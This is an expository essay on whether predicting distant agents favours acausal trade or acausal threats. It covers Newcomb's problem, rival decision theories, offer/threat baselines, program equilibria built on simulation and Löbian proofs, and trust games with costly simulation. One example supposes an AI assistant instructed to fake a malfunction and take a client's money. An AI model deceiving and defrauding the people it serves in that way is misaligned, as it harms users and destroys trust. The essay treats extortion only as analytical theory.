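# Does predicting distant agents favour acausal trade or acausal threats?

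## Trade and threats between agents who can never communicate

In acausal trade, two agents with no communication or causal contact each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. In acausal extortion, an agent tries to make another comply, also without contact, by adopting a policy of harming what the other values if it predicts a refusal. Both ideas come from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Both also depend on predicting what a distant agent will do without being able to ask it. It is not obvious whether this ability helps trade or extortion more.

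Suppose two civilisations are too far apart for any signal to pass between them. One cares only about reducing suffering and has little left to reduce. The other cares about art and has produced plenty of it, but still has a good deal of suffering. Oesterheld builds his case on a pair like this in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). In his example, the suffering-reducers can gain one more unit of what they want at home, or use the same effort to produce 100 units of what agents elsewhere want, for instance by founding a happy society that makes art and does science. The art-lovers face the same choice in reverse. The difference comes from diminishing returns, which *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) also gives as a source of gains from trade between causally disconnected regions. Both civilisations must care about what happens in places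 they will never see, because the art-lovers would have nothing to offer suffering-reducers who cared only about suffering nearby.

Ordinary traders use messages, contracts and reputations. Here prediction would have to replace all three. The suffering-reducers reason about what the art-lovers will do, and the art-lovers' decision depends on their own forecast of the suffering-reducers. If each side helps only when it forecasts help, a civilisation that withholds help loses the other's help. Backing out at the last moment doesn't avoid this, because a good forecast would include that decision.

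The same forecasting could support a threat. The art-lovers might adopt a policy of creating new misery in their own region unless the suffering-reducers devote resources to art. Since no message can reach the suffering-reducers, they would have to deduce the threat themselves.

### Why the decision theories disagree

Nothing the suffering-reducers give up affects whether the art-lovers help, so by that reasoning the sacrifice is a pure loss. Philosophers have argued over this kind of reasoning since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in only if it predicted that the player would take the opaque box alone.

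| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column. This dominance argument seems conclusive, but most people who take one box leave with $1 million, while most who take both leave with $1,000.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about, so its followers take both boxes. Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probabilities, such as the probability of the million given that the player takes one box, so its followers take only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* expresses the causal side's objection by calling cooperation with a psychological twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that the act is a sign of a good result but does nothing to produce one.

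Newcomb's problem is relevant to distant civilisations because of an argument in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979). In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each do better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In Lewis's version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other does not take the $1,000. The other prisoner's decision replaces the forecast in Newcomb's problem. Nobody has to make a prediction, as long as some process tends to have the same outcome as the player's choice. A similar person in the same predicament is such a process, and presumably a similar civilisation is too.

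Lewis would take the thousand however alike the prisoners were. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, started from Lewis's replicas and reached the opposite conclusion. He imagined a deterministic universe with two mirror-image halves. A person who throws a stone at a bird in one half does not cause their double's throw in the other, but can be certain it will happen. Leslie called this "quasi-causation". He thought the dominance argument wrongly treated the two choices as disconnected. In his view, someone who had watched a replica match their every arm wave for hours would not defect on the small chance that the replica was about to malfunction.

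Cooperation on these grounds is called superrationality, a term Douglas Hofstadter coined in 1983. In his donation game, as Oesterheld presents it, 20 people each answer C or D by post. Each C gives every other participant $2, and each D gives its sender $5. All the participants know that they think alike about such problems. If everyone sends C, each gets $38. A lone defector gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. D dominates because it earns its sender $5 more than C whatever the others send, but if everyone sends D for that reason, each gets only $5.

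Defenders of causal decision theory reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. They can grant that a player should cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor makes its forecast, since that would cause a better forecast. But Oesterheld points out that this does not apply to distant civilisations. Preparing in advance helps only if the model or copy is based on the agent as it is after preparing, and nothing the suffering-reducers did affected the art-lovers' reasoning. A strict causal decision theorist therefore has no reason to join an acausal trade or give in to an acausal threat. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30 per cent of professional philosophers favoured taking two boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and 20 per cent favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory leaned further towards two.

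Gaining information can weaken the evidential case for cooperating. In Oesterheld's version of the donation game, a postal worker who has almost always forecast replies correctly tells a participant that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The participant's own choice no longer gives evidence about what the others will do, so the participant defects. Everyone else hears much the same and also defects. Oesterheld's phrase for this is "lack of knowledge is evidential power". This is a problem for anyone who hopes to trade by prediction, because learning the other side's final decision can remove the reason for cooperating with it.

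An updateless agent avoids this problem by following the policy it would have judged best before learning about its particular situation. Before the agent meets the postal worker, its best policy is to cooperate whatever the postal worker says, since similar participants will probably choose the same policy. Counterfactual mugging is a starker example. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks for $100, and on heads it pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the expected value of a policy of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing tails, although paying then gains it nothing.

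Followers of functional decision theory, a close relative, choose as if they were fixing the output of their own decision procedure. *Newcomb's Problem* explains that in the problem it is named after, this output affects both the act and the forecast, so they take one box. In Wolfgang Schwarz's summary, the argument for the theory is that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent, and one-boxers fare better. Causal theorists deny that being good for the agent makes a pattern of behaviour rational. The dispute is unresolved, and whether acausal trade and acausal threats are possible depends on it.

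### Offers, threats and the default outcome

An offer makes the other party better off than some baseline, and a threat makes it worse off. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which threats work, uses a "default option" as the baseline and tentatively defines it as what an agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility. For distant agents, the default outcome is what would happen if each pursued its own aims and attempted neither trade nor threat.

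In a trade, both agents change what they do and both end up better off than the default. In extortion, one agent threatens to make the other worse off than the default unless it gets something, and carrying out the threat usually harms the threatener too. Retaliation also leaves both worse off, but it responds to a harmful or uncooperative act by the other side. The art-lovers are trading if they would relieve misery they had neglected in return for art, but extorting if they create misery they would never otherwise have wanted so that they can get something for stopping.

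Without the baseline, trade and threats are hard to tell apart. The same essay observes that extortion has the payoff structure of bargaining, since both sides would rather settle than see the bad outcome happen. *Extortion and trade negotiations* distinguishes them by what happens when the two sides don't settle. A negotiator who walks away leaves the other party at the default, whereas an extorter who carries out a threat leaves the victim below it. The extorter also ends up below the default, and only made the threat in the hope that the victim would give in.

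The test depends on agreement about what the default is. In the Cuban missile crisis, the same essay notes, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviets took it to be a world in which countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans did in Turkey, so each side could see the other as departing from normal conduct. The essay's other cases are less clear. A photographer who sells compromising pictures back to an adulterous couple is a blackmailer, but one who caught the couple in the background by accident and charges to suppress the shot may not be.

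Philosophers of coercion also have difficulty distinguishing offers from threats. Kiener's *Coercion* sets out Nozick's distinction between a statistical baseline (what normally happens) and a moral baseline (what ought to happen). Suppose a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer relative to the statistical baseline but a threat relative to the moral one. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Later critics objected to how he drew the baselines and to choosing between them based on the recipient's preference.

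A default based on each agent's own aims is closer to the statistical baseline, and it gives the uncomfortable verdict in the slave owner's case. Distant agents could apply it without a shared morality, but they would need to know a lot about each other. Suppose the art-lovers stage blood sports and would stop in exchange for art. Whether that is a trade depends on whether they would stage blood sports even with no prospect of getting art in return. To settle this, the suffering-reducers have to know why the blood sports take place, as well as correctly predicting that they do.

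### What an agent may need to know

Predictive access is how accurately one agent can work out whether another exists, what it values and how it behaves, and how much effort that takes. It covers four kinds of knowledge, and an agent can have some of them without the others.

Acausal trade and threats may require an agent to know that the other agent exists, and no observation can establish this for a civilisation out of causal reach. The usual argument that such civilisations exist is statistical. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* argues that the universe is probably vast or infinite and so contains a great many civilisations. This supports belief in trading partners and threateners equally, but doesn't identify any particular one.

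An agent may need to know what the other agent values, since it has to offer something the other wants or threaten something the other minds. Oesterheld thinks that studying biological and cultural evolution gives at least weak evidence about what distant agents value.

Trade also depends on how the other civilisation responds to incentives. Art-lovers have a reason to give something in return for a distant civilisation's art only if its decision to produce the art depends on what it predicts they will do. If it would produce the art regardless, or would never produce it, they have no reason to give anything in return.

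Finally, trades and threats both depend on follow-through, which means delivering the promised benefit or the threatened harm. By the time delivery is due, it leaves the agent worse off and achieves nothing further. A promise or a threat therefore needs a commitment, a binding decision to deliver anyway. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that pure causal decision theorists might be unable to commit to carrying out a threat, in which case targets could ignore their threats. The same inability would make them poor trading partners.

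How hard it is to get this knowledge depends on the method. Lewis regarded simulation, which means running a copy or detailed model of an agent, as the clearest example of a predictive process, but he allowed that even a very crude replica could carry some information. Detailed simulation is difficult. Leslie lists the obstacles to modelling one human choice: a scan fine enough to capture a brain might destroy it, the model would need the person's surroundings in immense detail, and small errors can grow quickly. Those obstacles arise even when the brain is within reach of a scanner. For an unreachable agent, the alternative is to reason in general terms about how agents of its kind decide.

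### How much dependence is enough

All of this feeds into one quantity. Dependence, written d, is the difference that an agent's choice makes to the probability that the other agent acts in its favour. If the art-lovers would help with probability 0.7 given that the suffering-reducers help, and 0.2 given that they don't, then d is 0.5. Complying with a proposal pays when

d × stake > cost

where the stake is what the agent stands to gain from the other's favourable act, and the cost is what compliance takes from it. Evidential theorists compute d from conditional probabilities. Causal theorists count only causal influence, so between isolated agents their d is always zero.

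In Newcomb's problem the stake is $1,000,000 and the cost of leaving the transparent box is $1,000. Let *a* be the probability that the predictor is right about a player who takes one box, and *b* the probability that it is right about a player who takes both. The expected winnings are:

- one box: *a* × 1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − *b*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking one box is better when (*a* + *b* − 1) × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000. Here *a* + *b* − 1 equals d, the chance of the million given one box minus its chance given two, so d must exceed 0.001. The predictor's average accuracy, (*a* + *b*)/2, equals (1 + d)/2, so it must exceed 50.05 per cent, which is barely better than a coin toss. Lewis gives the general condition that average reliability must exceed (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

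A predictor's good track record gives a player no reason to take one box unless the forecast would have been different for a different choice. Suppose a predictor forecasts "one box" for everybody, in a population where 90 per cent of people take one box. It is right 90 per cent of the time, but *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so *d* is zero and a player should take both boxes.

Consider a trade with invented numbers, in which each of two civilisations can give up 1,000 units of what it values to provide the other with 3,000. If both do so, each gains 2,000 on balance. If only one does, it loses 1,000 and the other gains 3,000. Giving is worthwhile when d × 3,000 > 1,000, so d must exceed one third, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 67 per cent. This threshold is much higher than in Newcomb's problem, entirely because the sacrifice is larger relative to the possible gain. With Oesterheld's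 ratio of 1 to 100, d need only exceed 0.01. In the donation game, cooperating costs $5 and the possible gain is $2 from each of 19 people, so cooperating is worthwhile if d for each of them exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13.

Gaps in knowledge quickly reduce d. In the invented trade, suppose d would be 0.8 if the partner were certain to exist, but there is only a one-in-two chance that it does. Then d falls to 0.4, which is still enough to make the trade worthwhile. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the partner misjudges what to make, d falls to 0.32 and the trade is no longer worthwhile.

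For the target of a threat, the stake is the harm, and d is how much compliance lowers the chance of suffering it. Unlike in the trade example, d can be negative, because a threatener that forecasts refusal may not adopt the threat, in which case compliance raises the chance of harm.

How easily an agent can learn any of this varies widely. In program games, each player submits code that the other players' code can read, so the information is readily available. In Roko's basilisk, a supposed threat by a future superintelligence against people alive today, the humans would have to predict a mind far more capable than their own. Predictive access might favour trade if the knowledge needed for trade is easier to get or less precise than the knowledge needed for threats, and it might favour threats if the reverse is true. It might also favour neither, because both need the same knowledge or because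 something else, such as who can commit first, decides the outcome.

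## Two programs that read each other's code

In a program game, the players submit programs that read each other's source code and then choose a move on the players' behalf. Here the move is to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs to the player:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

If the programs can't read each other's code, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each. If they can, a program can base its move on the other program's code. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own program.

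In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) interviewed Oesterheld about these games. Oesterheld's example of a literal program game involved a charity that publishes the code its AI system uses to allocate donations. For distant civilisations the model is an idealisation, because they can't send each other their code. The model also avoids the dispute between decision theories. The other program reads the submitted one, so writing a cooperative program can cause the other to cooperate, and a causal decision theorist has no objection to that. Follow-through is also guaranteed, because the author can't change the program's move afterwards.

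### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Several people came up with it independently from 1984 onwards, including Moshe Tennenholtz, whose 2004 paper introduced the term "program equilibrium". If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

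The two programs cooperate only if their texts match character for character. Both defect if one has an extra space, or if one author writes "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Acausal traders can't avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand, because they can't talk to each other.

Looser comparisons of text have a different weakness. A program needs to predict what the other will do, and the other's wording is a poor guide to that. Filan recalled a tournament in which many programs cooperated with any program that contained a particular string. Oesterheld remembered that the winner of an earlier tournament contained the right words but defected anyway.

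### Simulating the other program

A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the resulting move. This works if only one program does it. If both do, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever produces a move.

Oesterheld (2018) showed in *Robust program equilibrium* that a small change stops the regress. His ε-grounded program cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. This resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

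If both players submit this program with ε = 0.01, the first program has a 1 per cent chance of cooperating at once. Failing that, it runs the second, which has the same 1 per cent chance and otherwise runs the first again. The chance of exactly *k* simulations is (1 − ε)^*k* × ε. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, and its average length is

(1 − ε)/ε

which is 99 simulations for ε = 0.01, and close to 1/ε whenever ε is small. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that ran it copies the move, and so on back to the start. Both players get 3 every time.

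A program that always defects gets 5 when the ε-grounded program cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, for an average of 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε. This beats 3 only if ε is above one half. Occasional defection is harder to deter. If a program defects with probability *q* each time it runs, the ε-grounded program defects with probability (1 − ε)*q*, because it simulates with probability 1 − ε and then sees a defection with probability *q*. The two programs' moves are independent, and the deviating player's expected payoff is

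3 + [2 − 3(1 − ε)]*q* − (1 − ε)*q*²

For small *q*, this exceeds 3 when the bracket is positive, which happens when ε is above one third. So cooperation is an equilibrium only if ε is at most one third. At ε = 0.4, for example, a program that always defects gets 2.6, but one that defects a tenth of the time gets 3.014. If the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, the limit rises to two thirds, which is the figure given in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022).

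The limit also follows from the condition d × stake > cost. The ε-grounded program always cooperates with a cooperator and cooperates with a defector with probability ε, so d is 1 − ε. The cost of passing up a defection is 2, the difference between 5 and 3. The stake is 3, which is what the other's cooperation is worth to a player who nearly always cooperates. So d must reach two thirds, and ε can't exceed one third.

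| ε | Average simulations | Payoff to a program that always defects | Payoff to the ε-grounded program against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.33 | 0.67 |

Prediction takes little computation when ε is large, but defectors gain more from it. A player who expects to meet mostly ε-grounded programs can manage with two simulations on average, while one who expects many defectors has a reason to run a longer chain.

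### Three or more players

With three players, each program has two others to simulate, and each of those also has two. At ε = 0.01, the expected number of simulations is 1.98 at the first level, 3.92 at the second and more than 900 at the tenth. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if ε is below one half, the whole process finishes with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1 per cent here.

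Simulating just one opponent, picked at random, avoids the explosion. This is good enough in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where a player can punish everyone by defecting and needn't know who started it. It fails when a player has to punish the right opponent. In one of Cooper and colleagues' games, player 1 can punish only by taking 3 units from one of the other two players and giving them to the other. If a simulation shows player 2 defecting, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 started it or was retaliating against player 3.

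Their solution gives every program the same random sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it moves without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates all the players, itself included, on the same sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front. Every simulated program has a lower count than the program that ran it, so every chain of simulations ends. The simulations still multiply, but most are duplicates, so a program that stores its results can finish in a manageable time.

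The method depends on the shared random numbers, which separated civilisations would presumably lack. A sequence that both could calculate, such as the digits of π, would not work instead, because a program could recognise the complete sequence and defect only when it was not in a simulation.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the loss with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, so two pirates can punish a defector, but only if both hire lawyers. Without shared random numbers, they can't reliably detect a defection at the same time. One may hire a lawyer while the other keeps cooperating, and the defector keeps the gold. The first pirate then does better than 10 by defecting three quarters of the time. Cooper and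 colleagues prove that no programs that rely on simulation alone can sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness, whereas their programs can with it.

Another way to coordinate is to let all the players watch the same simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a device that runs the agents against each other and shows them the outcome before they move. A single simulation doesn't help, because agents who have watched one know that they are in the real game and can safely defect. In the recursive version, the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on. At each level, the device has a small chance, say 1 per cent, of stopping instead of running another simulation.

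An agent in this position can't tell whether it is real, and is much more likely to be one of the many simulated copies. A copy's defection earns nothing and appears in the record that the real agents will see. If each agent defects whenever the record shows a defection by the other, cooperating is the best policy for both. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the set-up is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, so established results about repeated games apply to it, including unpleasant ones. For instance, an agent could insist on defecting against a cooperating partner whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten.

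### Proving that the other program will cooperate

A program can predict another program without running it. A proof-seeking program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues worked out this idea using provability logic in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

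Two proof-seeking programs appear to face the same regress, since each must prove something about the other's search for a proof about it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, described this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and academics. Around 95 per cent guessed that the search would run out before finding a proof and the programs would defect.

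In fact they cooperate. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate".

1. If P has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
2. This follows from their code, so the proof system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. Löb's theorem says that whenever a proof system can prove this about a statement, it can prove the statement itself.
4. P therefore has a proof, and the programs find it and cooperate.

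The surprising step is Löb's theorem, which implies that a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements it can prove anyway. Any statement a reliable system can prove is true, but the system can't establish its own reliability in general.

The usual proof of the theorem constructs a sentence that refers to its own provability, which makes it hard to see why the circular reasoning works. Payor's lemma, a related result by James Payor, doesn't need such a sentence. It applies to programs with a slightly different rule. Let E be "everyone cooperates", and let F be "if E is provable, then E is true". Each program cooperates if it can prove F.

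1. If E is true, then F is true as well, because a conditional with a true conclusion is true.
2. So anyone who had a proof of E could extend it into a proof of F.
3. A proof of F would make every program cooperate, by the rule in its code, and so would make E true.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, if E is provable, then E is true. This is F, and the argument so far is a proof of it.
5. The programs can find that proof, so everyone cooperates.

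The argument works for any number of players. Both arguments assume that the programs can search for proofs without limit. Critch and colleagues use a version of Löb's theorem for searches with a length limit, and show that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

The same logic can also lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues consider a trusting program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. It never exploits another program and seems friendlier than the proof-seeking program, but by Löb's theorem two trusting programs each prove that both will defect, and then they do. In both cases the prediction is self-fulfilling, and the outcome depends on whether the programs search for a proof of cooperation or a proof of defection.

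Critch and colleagues left open what happens when a proof-seeking program meets a trusting one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled the question for a specific proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the programs make opposite moves. Since nobody can exploit the proof-seeking program, it must be the one that defects, getting 5 while the trusting program gets 0.

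Programs can cooperate by proof even when their code and methods of prediction differ. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld proved that a proof-seeking program and an ε-grounded one cooperate. The ε-grounded program copies whatever its opponent does, so if the proof-seeking program cooperates, both do, and Löb's theorem applies as before. For two civilisations that developed their methods separately, this is much more promising than requiring identical code.

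### Programs that would cooperate anyway

Both kinds of program also cooperate with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, so they get 3 when they could have got 5 by defecting. Art-lovers are in the same position when they give something in return for art that the other civilisation would have made anyway. To avoid this, a program must also predict what the opponent would do if the program didn't cooperate.

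Barasz and colleagues' prudent program makes a version of this check. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. The second proof is harder because, if the opponent also searches for proofs, the prudent program must show that this search would fail. This requires the extra assumption that the ordinary proof system is consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything.

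Oesterheld told Filan that he was not sure how bad it is to cooperate with unconditional cooperators. A sophisticated player might pick at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators. A program that exploited the first would lose the second's cooperation. Filan replied that most things in the world are not strategic at all, and that real tournaments contain plenty of badly written programs worth exploiting. Oesterheld agreed about the tournaments. How much effort an agent should put into finding out whether its partner's cooperation is conditional therefore depends on what kinds of agents it expects to meet.

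### Proofs and simulations compared on cost

Critch and colleagues claim that proofs can take less computation than mutual simulation. A single proof settles the whole regress of each program predicting the other, which simulations work through one step at a time. If both programs start their search with the proof of mutual cooperation, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second.

That example assumes somebody has already found the proof and told the programs to try it first. Critch and colleagues concede that searching through all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. They expect practical systems to search more cleverly, and acknowledge a trade-off between speed and how much the two programs may differ. Agreeing on which proofs to try first is easier than agreeing on an entire text, but it is still a kind of coordination.

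Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, while running one is straightforward. Duclaux and colleagues call a complete search "computationally impractical" even for their own simple programs, and work out what the programs do by reasoning about them from outside. They checked their results by computer in the proof language Lean. The code, including the logical machinery, is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents wrote most of it over roughly two months.

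They also found that some predictions are inherently harder to prove than others. The programs can prove a self-fulfilling prediction of cooperation within the limit they already use. A proof that another program's search will fail may be longer than any proof that search considered, and how much longer is an open problem. So it can be easy to prove that a partner will cooperate but hard to prove that it would have defected otherwise, and the size of d depends on both.

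Simulation takes an average of (1 − ε)/ε program runs. Filan thought it wasteful to repeat the same exchange so many times when ε is small. Oesterheld suggested that a program could recognise the pattern and pick the length of the chain at random without running it. In the two-player game, proofs save only a modest amount of computation, because ε can be as high as one third, and simulation then takes only two runs on average. Proofs have the advantage when programs are short and written to be easy to analyse, or when there are many players and no shared random numbers. For large, opaque programs, simulation may be the only option. None of these models subtracts the computation used for prediction from the players' payoffs, which matters when one player must decide whether simulating the other is worthwhile.

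### What the folk theorem allows

By Tennenholtz's folk theorem, a set of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and gives every player at least their guaranteed minimum. A set of payoffs is feasible if some combination of independently chosen strategies produces it. A player's guaranteed minimum is the highest payoff they can get when the others try to minimize it, which is 1 in this prisoner's dilemma.

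The proof extends the copy-checking program. The players pick an outcome and submit programs that play it if everyone else has submitted the matching program. If one player hasn't, the other programs play whatever hurts that player most. That player then gets no more than the guaranteed minimum, and so has nothing to gain by deviating.

Mutual cooperation meets the condition, and so do many lopsided arrangements. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs here, the first gets 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player accepts this because the second player's program would otherwise always defect, leaving the first with at most 1. The second player could cooperate as little as a third of the time, which would yield about 4.33 and leave the first with exactly 1. The theorem matters for extortion because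 it allows demands backed by punishment as readily as fair exchanges.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can earn at most 1, and can earn that by submitting a program that always defects too. Full transparency therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. It also doesn't determine how the players will cooperate, and two players whose programs require different divisions of the gains will punish each other.

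Something other than transparency must determine which equilibrium the players reach. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs competing in a population. With eight programs and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, they found three groups of equilibria. In one group, the players always cooperate and get 2 each. In another, they always defect and get 0. The third contains a single symmetric equilibrium in which each player chooses at random among three programs, both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each gets 1.5 on average. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose the proof-seeking program with probability at least 1/9.

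They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population that began with a random mix of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. With a library of ten programs, 97.5 per cent did. The eight-program result relies on an assumption about proof lengths that nobody has proved or disproved. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9 per cent of populations reached full cooperation.

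This is good evidence that cooperation tends to win when programs meet repeatedly and the successful ones spread, but it is weaker evidence about two players who each choose once. Civilisations that never interact can't watch which policies succeed against each other and copy them, so they would have to arrive at the same equilibrium by reasoning alone.

Distant agents would also be unable to read each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program a set of probabilities about which program it faces. They prove that partial transparency adds no stable outcomes to the original game if players do not randomise and each can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other but makes a different move. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is then mutual defection. In their experiments, greater transparency raised both the highest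 level of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the level that populations reached, with narrow exceptions.

Distant civilisations are near the opaque end of this range. The suffering-reducers might learn a lot about how civilisations like the art-lovers usually reason. But this would support a trade only if it also helped them distinguish art-lovers who would keep their side of the trade from otherwise similar ones who would not.

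## Paying to simulate another player before trusting them

In a program game, both players read each other's code at no cost. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games in which only one player, the simulator, can pay a fixed cost to learn exactly what the other will do before choosing the best reply. The other player either never learns whether the simulator paid to simulate them or can't react to it.

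In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant that would manage the money and make a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble would split. But Bobble may have told the assistant to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
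|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

### The trust game at different prices

If Alice can't simulate the assistant, Bobble, she walks out and both get nothing. She would trust Bobble if the chance of it defecting were below one in five, but if she trusted it, Bobble would get 150 by defecting and only 25 by cooperating.

Now suppose that Bobble shares some of the assistant's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what it will do. It would be convenient if Alice always checked and Bobble always cooperated, but this isn't stable. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would learn nothing from checking, so she would save the $7,000 and trust blindly. Bobble would then do better by defecting. In equilibrium, each player therefore randomises in a way that leaves the other indifferent:

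- Cooperating earns Bobble 25 whether or not Alice checks. Defecting earns it 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she checks. These are equal if she trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or one sixth, and checks the rest of the time.
- Checking costs Alice *c* and saves her 100 whenever Bobble would have defected. This breaks even if Bobble defects with probability *c*/100, which is 7 per cent here.

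Alice's expected payoff is then 25(1 − *c*/100) − *c*, or 25 − 1.25*c*.

| Cost of checking | Alice checks | Bobble defects | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 5/6 | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 5/6 | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | never | usually | 0 | 0 |

When checking gets cheaper, Bobble becomes more honest, but Alice checks just as often. This is because the rate of checking that keeps Bobble indifferent depends only on Bobble's payoffs, which don't include the cost of checking. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, the simulator's strategy stays constant as the cost changes while the other player's strategy changes linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium changes abruptly. They also prove that if the simulator checks only some of the time, the information must be worth exactly what it costs, since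 she would always check if it were worth more and never check if it were worth less.

Alice always trusts Bobble if it cooperates, and trusts it with probability 1/6 if it defects. The dependence d is the difference between these probabilities, 5/6, which is also the rate at which she checks. Her trust is worth 150 to a defector, and Bobble gives up 125 of that by cooperating. Defecting reduces its expected gain from her trust by 5/6 × 150 = 125, so Bobble does equally well either way. Alice's ability to predict Bobble gives it a reason to cooperate only to the extent that she is likely to use it.

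Bobble gains from being predictable because it has no other way to make a believable promise. It gets 25 whenever simulating it costs Alice less than 20, so it has a reason to bring the cost below 20 but not to reduce it further, even though Alice gains from every further reduction.

Even a low simulation cost doesn't guarantee cooperation. In one equilibrium, Bobble defects and Alice, expecting this, walks out without simulating Bobble. At a cost of 7, this equilibrium survives even if Bobble cooperates up to 28 per cent of the time, because Alice would find a cooperative assistant too rarely to justify the cost. The equilibrium disappears only if someone pays Alice to run the simulation.

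### Where simulation helps and where it does harm

If the simulator always simulated, the other player would in effect move first, choosing the action whose best reply gave it the highest payoff. Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as one in which any such outcome is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game. They prove that if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, such a game has an equilibrium in which the simulator sometimes simulates and both players do better than in every original equilibrium. The proof assumes that when the simulator has several equally good replies, the other player doesn't care which one the simulator picks. Simulation therefore helps both players when a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation.

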